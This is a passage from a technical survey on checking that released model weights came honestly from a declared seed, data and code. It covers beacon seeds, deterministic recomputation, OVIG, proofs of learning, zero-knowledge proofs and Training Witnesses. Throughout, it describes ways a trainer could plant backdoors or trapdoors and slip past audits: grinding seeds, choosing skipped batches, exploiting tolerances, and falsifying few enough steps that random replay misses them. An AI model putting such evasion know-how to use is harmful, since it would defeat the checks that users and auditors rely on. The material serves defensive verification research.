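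|---|---|---|---|
| Generating a frozen layer with 200,704 weights | 0.001 seconds | 17 minutes | $0.60 |
| Generating all the initial weights of a model with a billion weights | 0.1 seconds | 29 hours | $58 |
| Training a small image classifier for 30 epochs | 7.5 minutes | 15 years | $260,000 |
| Training a model with a billion weights on 300 billion tokens | 52 days | 150,000 years | $2.6 billion |

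These are rough estimates for a processor that costs $2 an hour. The times for generating weights are assumptions. The image classifier takes 15 seconds per epoch, as in Prabhu and colleagues' tests. The last row assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and uses the common rule of six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens each.

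For a language model of this size, grinding through complete runs costs about 45 million times as much as grinding through initial weights. But the developer may find cheaper methods. If the property already showed after 1% of the run, the cost would fall from $2.6 billion to $26 million. A more common property also takes fewer trials to find. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) uses test accuracies from 500 runs with different seeds to simulate "seed hacking", the practice of reporting only the seeds that make a method look good. With 500 runs, a dishonest trainer would have a 63% chance of finding a one-in-500 property, but only a 0.05% chance of finding a one-in-2²⁰ property.

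### Logging abandoned runs

Even with an honest beacon, a trainer could publish a million commitments for the same time T, each with a different comment in the code. The beacon value would turn these into a million unrelated seeds, and the trainer could keep one without disclosing the rest. Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much this kind of selection would help an owner in their audits. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor checks a random tenth, there is a 35% chance that the sample contains no bad items. If the owner can secretly draw five samples and choose which one the auditor sees, the chance of having a clean sample to show rises to 88%.

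Their solution requires each commitment to use a name the parties agreed on in advance, and every server to accept only one commitment per name. After the draw, the auditor asks the servers directly what they registered. The owner therefore cannot hide an unwelcome result by claiming that a server failed. The rule works if at least one of the required servers enforces it honestly.

A developer could register training runs in the same way, for example as "version 2, run 1", and publish the reason for abandoning each one. If the log lists 20 draws and the developer releases one of the resulting models, their chance of obtaining a given one-in-2²⁰ property is at most about 1 in 52,000. A run that crashes and restarts with the same seeds does not count as another draw, because it should produce the same model. Only the number of new seeds needs a limit. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model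 Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) similarly ask for a fixed limit, which auditors can check, on retries when a finished model generates text, so that nobody can restart until they get a preferred random draw.

A log cannot show that the developer registered runs under another company's name, and Karamuk and colleagues leave others to link names to accountable organisations. The log also does not cover private experiments before the first commitment. These may be extensive, since Berghoff assumes that the final run can account for only a small fraction of a project's computing. The developer may use them to find data or settings that produce the wanted property with almost any seed, even though they do not help it predict the beacon's seed.

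### Decisions during the run

Large runs rarely go to plan. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led Meta's engineers to restart the training of a model with 175 billion weights by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the error rose out of control, the engineers returned to an earlier saved state and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. During the run, they also briefly tried a different optimisation method and switched to a newer version of their training software.

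*PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) describes about 20 sudden jumps in the error during the training of Google's largest model of the time. Each time, the engineers restarted from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, and the jump did not recur. The batches did not seem to be faulty, because training on them from a different saved state caused no jump.

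Such repairs are reasonable, but no seed determines them. If the public would accept any whole number of skipped batches from 200 to 500, each jump gives the developer 301 options. Twenty jumps give 301²⁰ combinations, or about 165 bits of freedom, far more than the 30 bits the NSA could have had with the NIST curves. A developer could test only a tiny fraction of these combinations, but with 1% of the run left, each trial for the billion-weight model in the table would cost about $25 instead of $2,500. Shumailov and colleagues' attack needed only ten chosen batches at the end of training, so the final part of a run needs especially strict rules.

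The developer can remove much of this freedom by putting the repair rule into the committed code. The program might go back 100 steps whenever the error doubles and then skip 300 batches. For problems that nobody foresaw, the developer could publish the proposed change and then use a new beacon value to reshuffle the remaining data. They could still choose a harmful change, but they could no longer match it to a data order they already knew.

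Outsiders also need to know that the log is complete. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a signed record of every training step. Each entry depends on the previous one, so a developer cannot easily insert an undeclared update. Keeping this record made training at most 19% slower for a model with about 2 billion weights. The checker needs the complete initial state, but the record does not show how that state was chosen, so the record would complement a beacon seed rather than replace it.

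A developer who saved the model at many points during training can also choose which saved state to release after the last step. With 386 saved states, as in the SwaFlow release, this choice adds at most 8.6 bits. Combined with 20 logged runs, that makes 7,720 candidates and at most about a 0.7% chance of finding a given one-in-2²⁰ property. Neighbouring states are very similar, so the true chance is probably lower. The developer could remove this choice by committing to release the final state, or the one that scores best on a test fixed in advance.

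### Components that are pure random draws

The defence is complete for components that contain only random numbers and stay fixed during training, such as the frozen table A in Bogdanov and colleagues' networks and the random weights gᵢ and bᵢ in the Fourier-feature method. A checker regenerates them from the public seed and compares them with the released file, without the training data or any retraining. If they match, the trainer did not fit them to a key. For the Fashion-MNIST network, this means comparing 200,704 numbers, which takes a fraction of a second.

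The generator needs an exact specification. Prabhu and colleagues describe a standard formula for turning two uniform random numbers, u₀ and u₁, into a normally distributed one:

z = √(−2 ln u₀) · cos(2πu₁)

Two mathematics libraries may round the last digit of this result differently. The developer can prevent this by specifying the arithmetic exactly. A small tolerance would also be safe against the known construction, which typically moves each weight in the Fashion-MNIST layer by about 0.04. If the checker accepted differences of up to 0.0000001 in each weight, the trainer could change a row's product with the key by at most 0.00008, far too little to plant a trapdoor.

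A public beacon can also fix the random noise used to certify a model's robustness. If the developer commits to the finished model and the test images before the beacon value appears, anyone can regenerate the noise and repeat the certification. Noise from a tampered generator like the one Dahiya and colleagues built would then differ from the regenerated noise. Differential privacy is an exception among purely random draws, because its noise has to stay secret.

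Even if a frozen layer passes the check, the layers trained on top of it could contain a different trapdoor. In most networks, training also changes the initial weights, so they no longer appear in the released file. A public seed then establishes only where the run started, and a checker still has to confirm that the declared training steps lead from there to the released weights.

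## Recomputing a training run to check the released weights

The most direct way to confirm that weights came from a public seed is to repeat the computation and compare the results, as people do for the constant b in P-256. But training with the same seed, data and code on two computers often produces slightly different weights, even without tampering. A checker therefore has to remove these differences or decide how large a difference to accept.

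### Why an honest repeat can give different weights

Computers store the numbers used in training in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

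Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 with 32-bit precision and then rounds the total to 16 bits. One order gives 23.390625 and another gives 23.375.

Training consists largely of such sums. A graphics processor (GPU) divides each long sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combines their partial totals. GPU types differ in the number and size of their computing units, so they divide the work differently. Software libraries also choose between several programs for the same operation, partly by measuring which is fastest. Spreading a run over more GPUs changes the order of addition again.

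*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further causes of differing results. Some programs compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Even a public seed can produce different random numbers on different platforms, because each has its own generator. Donaghy and colleagues instead use a generator that computes the i-th random number directly from the seed and i.

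Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences can grow. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights when they repeated a run on the same type of GPU, but when they used different types, the weights differed more and more as training went on.

### Sharing the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues' remedy lets an auditor with a different GPU reproduce the trainer's weights exactly:

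1. The trainer computes each layer with 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits, so the rounding usually removes them.
2. Rounding fails when a value lies near the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, because two GPUs may then round in opposite directions. The trainer records in a log whether each such value went up or down.
3. The auditor repeats the run and follows the log wherever it contradicts the auditor's own rounding.

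For example, if both parties round to whole numbers, the trainer's GPU might compute 2.4999 and the auditor's 2.5001. The trainer rounds to 2 and logs "down", so the auditor also uses 2 instead of 3. If the values were 2.9999 and 3.0001, both would round to 3, but the trainer would round up and the auditor down. Copying the trainer's direction would give the auditor 4, so the trainer logs "ignore" for values this close to a number the format can represent.

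The team tested the method on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from random initial values, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. In both tasks, the trainer and the auditor ended with identical weights.

The main drawback is the storage the log needs. After compression, it took about 96 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50, or roughly 7.5 terabytes over 100 passes through the data. The auditor needed only a small part of the log, about 25 corrections per step. With somewhat coarser rounding, the auditor needed no corrections in these tests, but training took longer.

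### Making different chips give the same bits

Later systems avoid the log by controlling the arithmetic. Some of this work began with inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers. Willison (2025) quotes a Thinking Machines Lab post explaining that the same prompt can get different answers because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how its software splits up the sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, builds on Thinking Machines Lab's fix, which makes the results independent of the number of requests.

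*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also kept the results identical when engineers split a model over different numbers of GPUs, and matched them bit for bit to the calculations in training. This match matters for checking reinforcement learning, because the two runs could diverge if the checker's copy generated a single different word.

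The simplest goal for training is to get the same weights twice on the same equipment. According to a comparison in *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's Megatron Core training software does this in only 2% more time, but the software's guarantee does not cover a different number of GPUs or another manufacturer's chips. A developer can use it to repeat its own run, but an outsider would need a matching set of machines.

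Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a language model that outsiders can check on other hardware. It has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 GPUs over 27.8 days. Their RepOps library performs every sum in a fixed order and gives the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers. They published the data, the training code, a hash of the full state after every step, and the state itself after every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step and compare the hash.

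Repeating the whole run on one machine would take years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. If every step passes, the final weights must have come from the declared run. But if a trainer tampered with ten of the 80,957 steps, as in Shumailov and colleagues' attack, and volunteers checked only a random 1% of steps, the volunteers would have about a 10% chance of detecting it.

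The run also has weaknesses as a public procedure. RepOps is proprietary, so auditors who use it depend on software from the developer they are checking. The seed was 42, a popular choice among programmers, and did not come from a beacon. The team revised the recipe after an earlier run developed problems at around 116 billion tokens. None of this suggests a trapdoor, but auditors cannot learn from an exact replay how many alternatives a developer tried before the final run.

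Fixing the order of addition is not always enough, because manufacturers round intermediate results differently. Rhyner and colleagues' system, CertiSum, avoids this problem by adding without intermediate rounding, so the sum is the same in any order. It uses a 4-bit format in which each number is one of a few simple values, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 6, multiplied by a power of two. The products are simple too, so the GPU's 32-bit running total is usually wide enough to hold their sum exactly.

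CertiSum uses a quick calculation to confirm that a total will fit, and switches to slower exact arithmetic when the quick calculation can't confirm it. In one test, 99.2% of the matrix results needed no more digits than the ordinary total provides. The team trained the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical states on both.

| System | What can change without changing the weights | Extra training time |
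|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | The type of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Megatron Core | Nothing, since it only repeats runs on the same set-up | 2% |
| RepOps, as used for OPEN-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | The number and type of processors | 420–580% |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | The number of GPUs and their manufacturer | 12–77% |

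The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each team measured against its own baseline. They still suggest that repeating a run exactly on different manufacturers' hardware is becoming practical, although CertiSum's 200 steps are a much shorter test than OPEN-1B's complete run.

### Settling a dispute over a repeated run

If an auditor's repeat ends with different weights, outsiders need to know whether the trainer or the auditor made the mistake. Srivastava and colleagues use a binary search. Both parties save hashes of the weights at the same points during their runs and then proceed as follows:

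1. They compare the final hashes. If these match, there is no dispute.
2. If the hashes differ, they compare the ones from the middle of the run. A match means that the disagreement began in the second half, and a mismatch means that it began in the first.
3. They keep halving the disputed stretch until they find two neighbouring points where they agree on the first hash but not on the second.
4. A judge repeats only the training between those two points and sees whose result is correct.

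For a run with 80,000 saved points, the search takes about 17 comparisons. A trainer who refuses to provide a hash in time fails the audit. The search works only if honest computers produce exactly the same results, since otherwise two honest parties would also find a point where their hashes differ.

Saving a hash after every step can take a lot of computing resources for a large model. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) therefore saves states at only a few points. When a dispute arises, both parties rerun the disputed stretch and save more states within it. With 20 states at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the run. Saving 100 reduces this to less than 1.1%, but increases the storage for a model with 8 billion weights from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

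After narrowing the dispute to a single step, Arun and colleagues narrow it further to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The judge then needs only about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The judge will accept the correct result as long as at least one party is honest, but will accept a false result if all of them are dishonest.

### Checks that accept small differences

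Other methods accept that honest computers can produce different results, and try to distinguish those differences from tampering. Jia and colleagues designed their method for a client that rents computers from several cloud companies. A main server trains the whole model in short stretches, and the client asks the other servers to repeat some of them. The client then measures how differently each pair of resulting models behaves on partly hidden pictures. Honestly trained models should form a tight cluster, and the client uses a statistical test to decide whether the main server's model belongs to it.

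The tests covered 15 set-ups, each with 16 servers, half of which planted trapdoors. The method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. It flagged all 120 dishonest servers and wrongly flagged one honest server.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The dishonest servers must not cooperate, and each must plant a different trapdoor. The method also needs about six honest servers to work reliably, and its behaviour test applies only to classifiers, not to models that generate text.

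To catch tampering, the client also has to repeat a stretch that the attacker tampered with. In Jia and colleagues' example, a run has 45 stretches. With 16 servers, repeating one stretch adds a third to the total work, but if the attacker tampers with only one, the client has a 1 in 45 chance of picking it. Later training may erase a trapdoor planted in one stretch, unless the attacker plants it at the very end, as Shumailov and colleagues did.

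*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of behaviour. Before training, someone repeats a short honest run on different GPUs and measures how much the gradients differ. The largest differences, multiplied by three as a safety margin, become the limit on the differences allowed later. The trainer then does the full run, saves its state at regular intervals, and commits to these states. A public random value is drawn only after this commitment, and it selects the intervals that a committee will replay.

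For each interval, the committee computes one gradient from its own final weights and one from the trainer's, using the same batch. It compares the two at many percentiles, because a single overall distance could hide a large change in a few weights. If the difference at any percentile exceeds its limit, the trainer fails.

In the tested intervals, OVIG caught every case of four kinds of cheating, such as leaving out a tenth of each batch or secretly using lower precision. Even without the safety margin, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in the main tests. Limits set on one dataset and used on another rejected at most 1.1% of honest steps with the margin included.

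Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the check's limits. At each step, the attacker adds as much of a harmful gradient as the check allows, to change the model's answers to particular questions. Without a check, the attacker changed 86% of the chosen answers in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. With OVIG checking every step, the attacker changed none, even though the questions were ones on which the model was nearly undecided, which made the attack easier. They did not test whether many small deviations could teach the model a secret trigger.

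OVIG added 14.3% to the computing for a modelled fine-tuning run in which five committee members replayed 5% of the intervals. At this rate, a trainer who tampers with a single interval escapes detection 95% of the time. To deter this, Su and colleagues rely on a deposit that a cheating trainer would lose. Their formula implies that if a trapdoor were worth $1 million to the trainer, the deposit and the payment for the work would together have to exceed about $21 million. Checking every interval would avoid this problem, but by extrapolation from their figures, it would take nearly three times as much computing as the training itself.

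### What a tolerance gives the trainer

When a check requires an exact match, the declared inputs determine a single acceptable file. A tolerance makes many files acceptable, and the trainer can choose among them after seeing the beacon's seed. This is another form of selection freedom, and it can be more useful to the trainer than a choice of seeds, because the trainer can calculate the best adjustment to the weights directly but has to grind through seeds at random.

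Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of a million input numbers by a weight and adding up the results, and a checker accepts errors of up to 0.00001 in each weight. The trainer secretly picks a pattern of a million +1s and −1s as the key, then raises each weight by 0.00001 where the pattern has +1 and lowers it by 0.00001 where the pattern has −1. For an input equal to the key, every change raises the score, for a total increase of 10. For an unrelated pattern of +1s and −1s, the changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only 0.01.

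A tolerance that seems tiny for the difference between each released weight and its recomputed value can still leave room for a trapdoor in a large model. The similar tolerance for a frozen random layer was safe only against a known construction. For a trained network, nobody has a complete list of the trapdoors that a given tolerance would exclude.

In Su and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's success depended heavily on the choice of check. Under OVIG, the attacker could add only about a millionth of the harmful gradient. A version of Jia and colleagues' method with seven servers let through about a tenth, and the attacker changed 64% of the chosen answers. Another check measured the overall distance between the trainer's weights and the committee's. It stopped the attack on Qwen3-4B when applied after every step, but the attack succeeded every time when the comparisons were 2,000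 steps apart. Su and colleagues built their own simplified versions of the competing methods, so the exact figures may favour OVIG.

Srivastava and colleagues' rounding log also lets the trainer choose how some values are rounded, even though the final weights match exactly. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the n values that the auditor would round either way and choose among up to 2ⁿ sets of decisions. There are about 25 such values per step, so the number of combinations soon becomes enormous. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that a trainer could plant a particular trapdoor this way, but they leave the question open. Each decision changes only the last digit of a number, and the resulting models differ less than models trained with different data orders. Software that gives the same bits on every chip removes this choice.

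### Which released models outsiders can recompute

Donaghy and colleagues sort current releases by how much the developers disclose. The table adds rough costs for one repeat of the main training run, using the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for grinding. The figure for OPEN-1B comes from its actual running time.

| Release | What the developers publish | What a repeat would give | Rough cost |
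|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM | The final weights and parts of the method | Outsiders cannot repeat the run | Not applicable |
| Pythia, with 1 billion weights | Weights, data and recipe | A similar model | $2,500 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Weights, data and recipe | A similar model | $33,000 |
| Marin 32B | Weights, data and recipe | A similar model | $1.3 million, assuming 5 trillion tokens |
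| Apertus | Weights, training code and all datasets | A similar model | $8.8 million, assuming 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens |
| OPEN-1B | Weights, data, code, seed, saved states and a hash for every step | The same weights, bit for bit | $64,000 |

OPEN-1B is the only release in the table whose weights outsiders can check by recomputing them, as they do with constants. Making this possible slowed training and lowered the model's quality. Because training was so slow, its developers used a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B's developers did. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

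Outsiders could still repeat an OLMo, Marin or Apertus run, and a large difference in behaviour between their model and the released one would be a reason to investigate. But similar behaviour would not rule out a trapdoor, and a comparison of the weights would have to allow for some difference.

For the weight-only releases, the main obstacle is that developers have not disclosed the training data. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. DeepSeek may therefore be able to repeat the run exactly, but outsiders cannot do so without the data. DeepSeek could give an auditor private access to the data and machines, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

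The costs in the table cover only the main training run, not the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that usually follow. They also assume ordinary software. Arithmetic as slow as OPEN-1B's would raise the estimate for Apertus to between 46 and 60 million dollars, while CertiSum's overhead would raise it to between 10 and 16 million. Several organisations could share the work by each starting from a different saved state. They would need the complete state at each starting point, including the optimiser's running averages, and the exact order of the data that follows.

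## Proofs of training that avoid a full recomputation

Repeating a training run takes at least as much computation as the original, and outsiders need the data to do it. A proof of training is evidence that the released weights came from the declared data and code, and checking it takes less computation than repeating the run. The methods differ in what the trainer records and in what the person checking the evidence (the verifier) has to trust.

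| Method | What the trainer records | What the verifier checks | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | Saved states and the data used between them | A few stretches of the run, by repeating them | That the other stretches are honest |
| Training-data checks | Saved states, data, code and seeds | Whether each saved state fits the data declared for it | That false data leaves a statistical trace |
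| Zero-knowledge proofs | A mathematical proof for each step | The proof, usually within seconds | Standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Training Witnesses | A signed, compressed record of every step | The signatures, and whether each entry continues the last | The starting state and the program that signs the record |
| Hardware attestation | A certificate from a security chip | The chip's signature | The chip's manufacturer |

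### Saved states and traces of the training data

Hengrui Jia and six co-authors proposed proof of learning in 2021 as a way to settle who owns a model. The owner saves the weights at regular points during training and records the data used in between. A verifier repeats a few of these stretches and compares the results with the saved states. A later version of the test measures the difference as

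error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

where Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the saved states at the two ends of the stretch, Ŵᵢ is the verifier's own result, and ‖ ‖ stands for distance. If the weights move a distance of 10 in both runs and finish 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The method proved unreliable because attackers found ways to forge saved states that passed such comparisons, and a verifier who repeats only a small part of a run will miss most forgeries. It was also a poor match for trapdoors from the start, since its designers had in mind a cheat who wants to avoid the cost of training. Someone who plants a trapdoor may be happy to pay for the whole run.

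Choi and colleagues developed cheaper tests that a verifier can apply to every stretch. The trainer hands over the data, the code, the settings and the saved states. The seed must come from the data, as described earlier, and it fixes the initial weights, the data order and the choice of examples to hold out of training. The tests then use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For an example d and a saved state W, the researchers define memorisation as

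M(d, W) = average error on held-out examples − error on d

M is the average error minus the error on d, so if the average error is 3.2 and the error on d is 2.9, M is 0.3. The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved it every 1,000 steps. On average, the model remembered each stretch of data best in the first state saved after training on it. A trainer who invents saved states instead of training cannot easily reproduce this pattern. When the researchers faked the later part of a run by drawing a straight line between two sets of weights, the error on held-out examples still looked normal, but the memorisation pattern disappeared. When they joined the opening part of one run to the closing part of another, the model's memory of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join.

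A related test puts an upper limit on how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much M rose for each example during a stretch and finds the level that a tenth of the held-out examples fall below. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should also fall below this level. If only 2% of the declared examples do, the trainer skipped at most 20% of them, because a tenth of 20% is 2%. In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit was close to the true figure even when the verifier checked only 1% of the examples.

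When the verifier uses 1% of the examples, the tests take 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any suspicious stretches of training that the verifier decides to repeat. The verifier sees the developer's data and weights, so the public has to trust the verifier's report.

These tests are much better at finding missing data than extra data, because a verifier cannot test the model's memory of examples they do not know about. Large additions push the weights unusually far in one stretch of training, and the researchers could see this when they added 50% more data of the same kind or 5% more of a different kind. They acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights. Memorisation also seems weaker near the end of training, where Shumailov and colleagues placed their ten chosen batches. Ten batches are only 1% of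 the data in a stretch of 1,000 steps. Su and colleagues used an adaptive attacker that tried to change particular answers without failing a check, and it got past their version of the memorisation test in at least one setting.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof can convince others that a computation is correct without showing them the data or the weights. This would help with the many models whose developers keep their training data secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual approach. The trainer commits to the data and the weights, rewrites the training step as a huge set of equations modulo a prime, and proves that the committed values satisfy them.

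Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the trainer claims that the four values of f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + 4xy, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 18.

1. The trainer adds up the two values of y and sends the result as a formula in x: g(x) = 5 + 8x. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 13 = 18.
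2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7, and computes g(7) = 61.
3. The trainer sends f(7, y) = 15 + 31y. The verifier confirms that the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 15 and 46, add up to 61.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, and gets 15 + 31 × 5 = 170. One evaluation of the original formula, f(7, 5), should also give 170.

A trainer who claimed the total was 20 would have to send a false g in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value at the verifier's random x, and the trainer would have to keep lying until the final check exposed the error. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

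Some operations in a neural network, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as equations. The trainer instead proves that each input-output pair for these operations appears in a public table of correct pairs. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models, using tables of 65,536 entries and numbers from a set of about 2²⁵⁴. By its formula, if a trillion values were checked against the tables, a false one would go undetected with a probability of about 2⁻²¹⁴.

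The verifier does not need to be present during training, because the trainer can derive each of the verifier's "random" choices by hashing everything sent so far. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

The commitments in this system rely on elliptic curves, so their fixed points need to be chosen with the same care as those in Dual EC. In simplified form, a commitment to two weights w₁ and w₂ is the point w₁G₁ + w₂G₂, where G₁ and G₂ are fixed points on the curve. A trainer who knew a number d with G₂ = dG₁ could later replace the weights with w₁ + d and w₂ − 1 without changing the commitment. The points therefore have to come from a public procedure, or the proof system could contain a trapdoor of its own.

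### How large a model these proofs can cover

Verifying the training steps of neural networks became feasible only recently. *zkDL* (2023) describes a proof for ReLU networks that handles many layers and steps together. According to Liu and Sharma, its published version takes less than a second per step for a model with 10 million weights.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) combined the proofs of successive steps into one that stays small however long the run lasts. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and can be checked in about a tenth of a second. Producing it took 22 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, trained on batches of 16 pictures. A comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster figure of about 15 minutes per step. At that rate, proving a run of 143,000 steps, as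 long as Pythia's, would take about four years for a model about a hundredth the size of the billion-weight Pythia model.

The largest models with proofs of actual training steps have 13 billion weights. Liao and colleagues reached this size by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Proving one step on a single example took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. At this rate, a thousand steps on the largest model would take nearly three days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports faster proofs for the same kind of training, at 17 to 31 seconds per step depending on the size of the added matrices. Each step's proof is 220 kilobytes, and the final proof for the whole run is 4.1 megabytes. A laptop can check the final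 proof in 0.18 seconds.

Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. Graphics processors are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, these values would take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory, so the program can run on a single processor only by working through the layers one at a time.

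Full training would be harder to prove, since every weight changes. Even if proving still cost only a thousand times as much as training, a proof for the billion-weight Pythia run, which cost $2,500 to train, would cost $2.5 million. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an earlier estimate of 500,000 times the cost of training, which would bring the cost of the proof to $1.25 billion.

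Existing proof systems cover a different computation from the one the processors perform during training. The proofs use whole numbers, which add up exactly in any order, while training normally uses floating-point numbers and rounds the results. To get a proof for the exact model file it releases, a developer would have to train with the proof's arithmetic from the start.

In June 2026 they published a design meant to avoid both problems, but nobody has built it yet. The trainer would publish hashes of the architecture, data and initial weights before the run, and then hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. An independent device would hash the traffic between the machines, which would make it harder to fabricate a run. An auditor would later choose steps at random. The trainer would repeat them and prove, using the processors' real floating-point arithmetic, that sampled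 calculations match the published hashes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. They list thirteen unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights for each word.

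Liang and colleagues offer a proof that takes much less computation, but it inspects the finished model rather than verifying how it was trained, even though the paper calls it a proof of training. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. The parts of the calculation that the researchers timed took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training lasted. A model with a trapdoor could get the same score as one without, because the auditor's text would not contain the key.

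### Training Witnesses

Training Witnesses, the signed training record that Liu and Sharma proposed in September 2026, avoids a mathematical proof of every step. A signing program runs alongside the training on the trainer's own computers and does the following:

1. It records hashes of the training code and the complete initial state, which consists of the weights and the optimiser's running averages.
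2. Before each step, it records a short sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimiser's state and a hash of the batch.
3. After the step, it records the new sketch and the new hash.
4. It combines the record so far with a secret to get a random number. In about 1% of cases, this number tells it to repeat the step with the declared code and compare the results.
5. It signs the entry, which also contains a hash of the previous one, and replaces its signing key.

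A verifier checks the signatures, confirms that each step begins where the last one ended, and compares the released weights with the final entry. The program repeats steps on the same hardware, so rounding differences do not interfere. In a test with a 2-billion-weight model split over two processors, training slowed by at most 19% and memory use rose by at most 11%.

Hashing billions of weights after every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each row of weights by a fixed matrix and hashes the much shorter result, called a sketch. For example, a sketch might multiply a row's three weights by 0.6, 0.48 and 0.64 and add up the products. Changing any one weight changes the total, so someone hiding a change must alter at least two weights so that the effects cancel out. Raising the first weight by 0.048 adds 0.0288 to the total, and lowering the second by 0.06 subtracts the same amount.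 In general, if the sketch keeps l numbers for each row, a hidden change must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

Liu and Sharma also tested an attacker who knows the sketch. They took a model with 100 million weights and tried to change its output on chosen texts while keeping its sketch and its ordinary behaviour the same. The sketch exposed every altered model they report. This is encouraging, but a practical test does not rule out a better attack.

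### What random replay can catch

If the program repeats each step with probability p, and a repeat always exposes a false step, the chance of catching a trainer who falsified k steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps in the run | Chance of detection, 1% repeated | Chance of detection, 10% repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% |
| 500 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

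Random replay is good at detecting cheating spread over a long training run. When Liu and Sharma inserted undeclared text evenly throughout training, they almost always detected it at the amounts earlier research had found sufficient to plant a trapdoor. But random replay would usually miss a trainer who falsified only ten steps.

The sketches also stop a trainer from performing every recorded step honestly but editing the weights between steps, which replaying the steps would not detect. The sketch at the start of each step has to match the sketch at the end of the previous one, so the trainer can only make an undeclared change by recording it as a false step, which the program might repeat. The chance of catching a single false step is still 1%.

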